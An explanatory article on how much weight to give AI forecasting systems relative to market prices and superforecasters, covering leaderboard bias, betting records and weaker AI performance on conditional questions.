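Many questions have no market price, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. For a yes/no question about the next few months, like those in these contests, rough parity with superforecasters is enough to justify using a leading system alone, because a slightly better forecast wouldn't be worth the expense and delay. A small pool of good systems would probably be better still.

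If the question does have a market price, the natural choice is to combine the two. The formula for weighting a forecaster against a crowd gives the system's share:

| System's true lead over the market | Forecasts typically 10 points apart | Forecasts typically 20 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (Cassi's measured lead) | 100% | 78% |
| 0.011 | 100% | 64% |
| None | 50% | 50% |
| −0.010 | 0% | 38% |

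Cassi's measured lead is probably too high, because the system drew attention by topping the leaderboard. A listener who halves the lead and assumes that the system's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 20 points would give the system about 64% of the weight. If they typically differ by 10 points, she would ignore the market, but an error of 0.01 in the estimated lead would then greatly change the weight. Leaderboards would be more useful if they published this typical difference alongside each entry's score.

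The listener also needs to know whether the system saw the market price, because its agreement with the market is much weaker evidence if it did. A developer could test this by running the system with and without access to prices, as the institute did with its own models.

Betting directly tests whether a system can improve on the market's forecasts, because it makes money only where the two disagree. According to the Hindustan Times, the AI company FutureSearch bet on questions where its system's forecasts differed from the market's, and its $100,000 portfolio grew by 6% between June and September. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which takes nearly sixteen doublings. Growing money that fast requires repeatedly risking a large part of it, and traders who did the same and lost don't make the news. FutureSearch's modest gain is in some ways more informative,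 although three months of bets is a short record.

A system deserves no weight if its forecasts barely differ from the market price, since it is then redundant, or if it does much worse than the price without making different mistakes, since it would then only add errors. Even an excellent record is little reason to trust a system on questions unlike those it was tested on. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year before its conversation with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts thought that the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these. A government choosing between two policies usually faces a conditional question, and for now it would be unwise to decide how far to trust a system's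 answer solely from its rank on ordinary yes/no questions.
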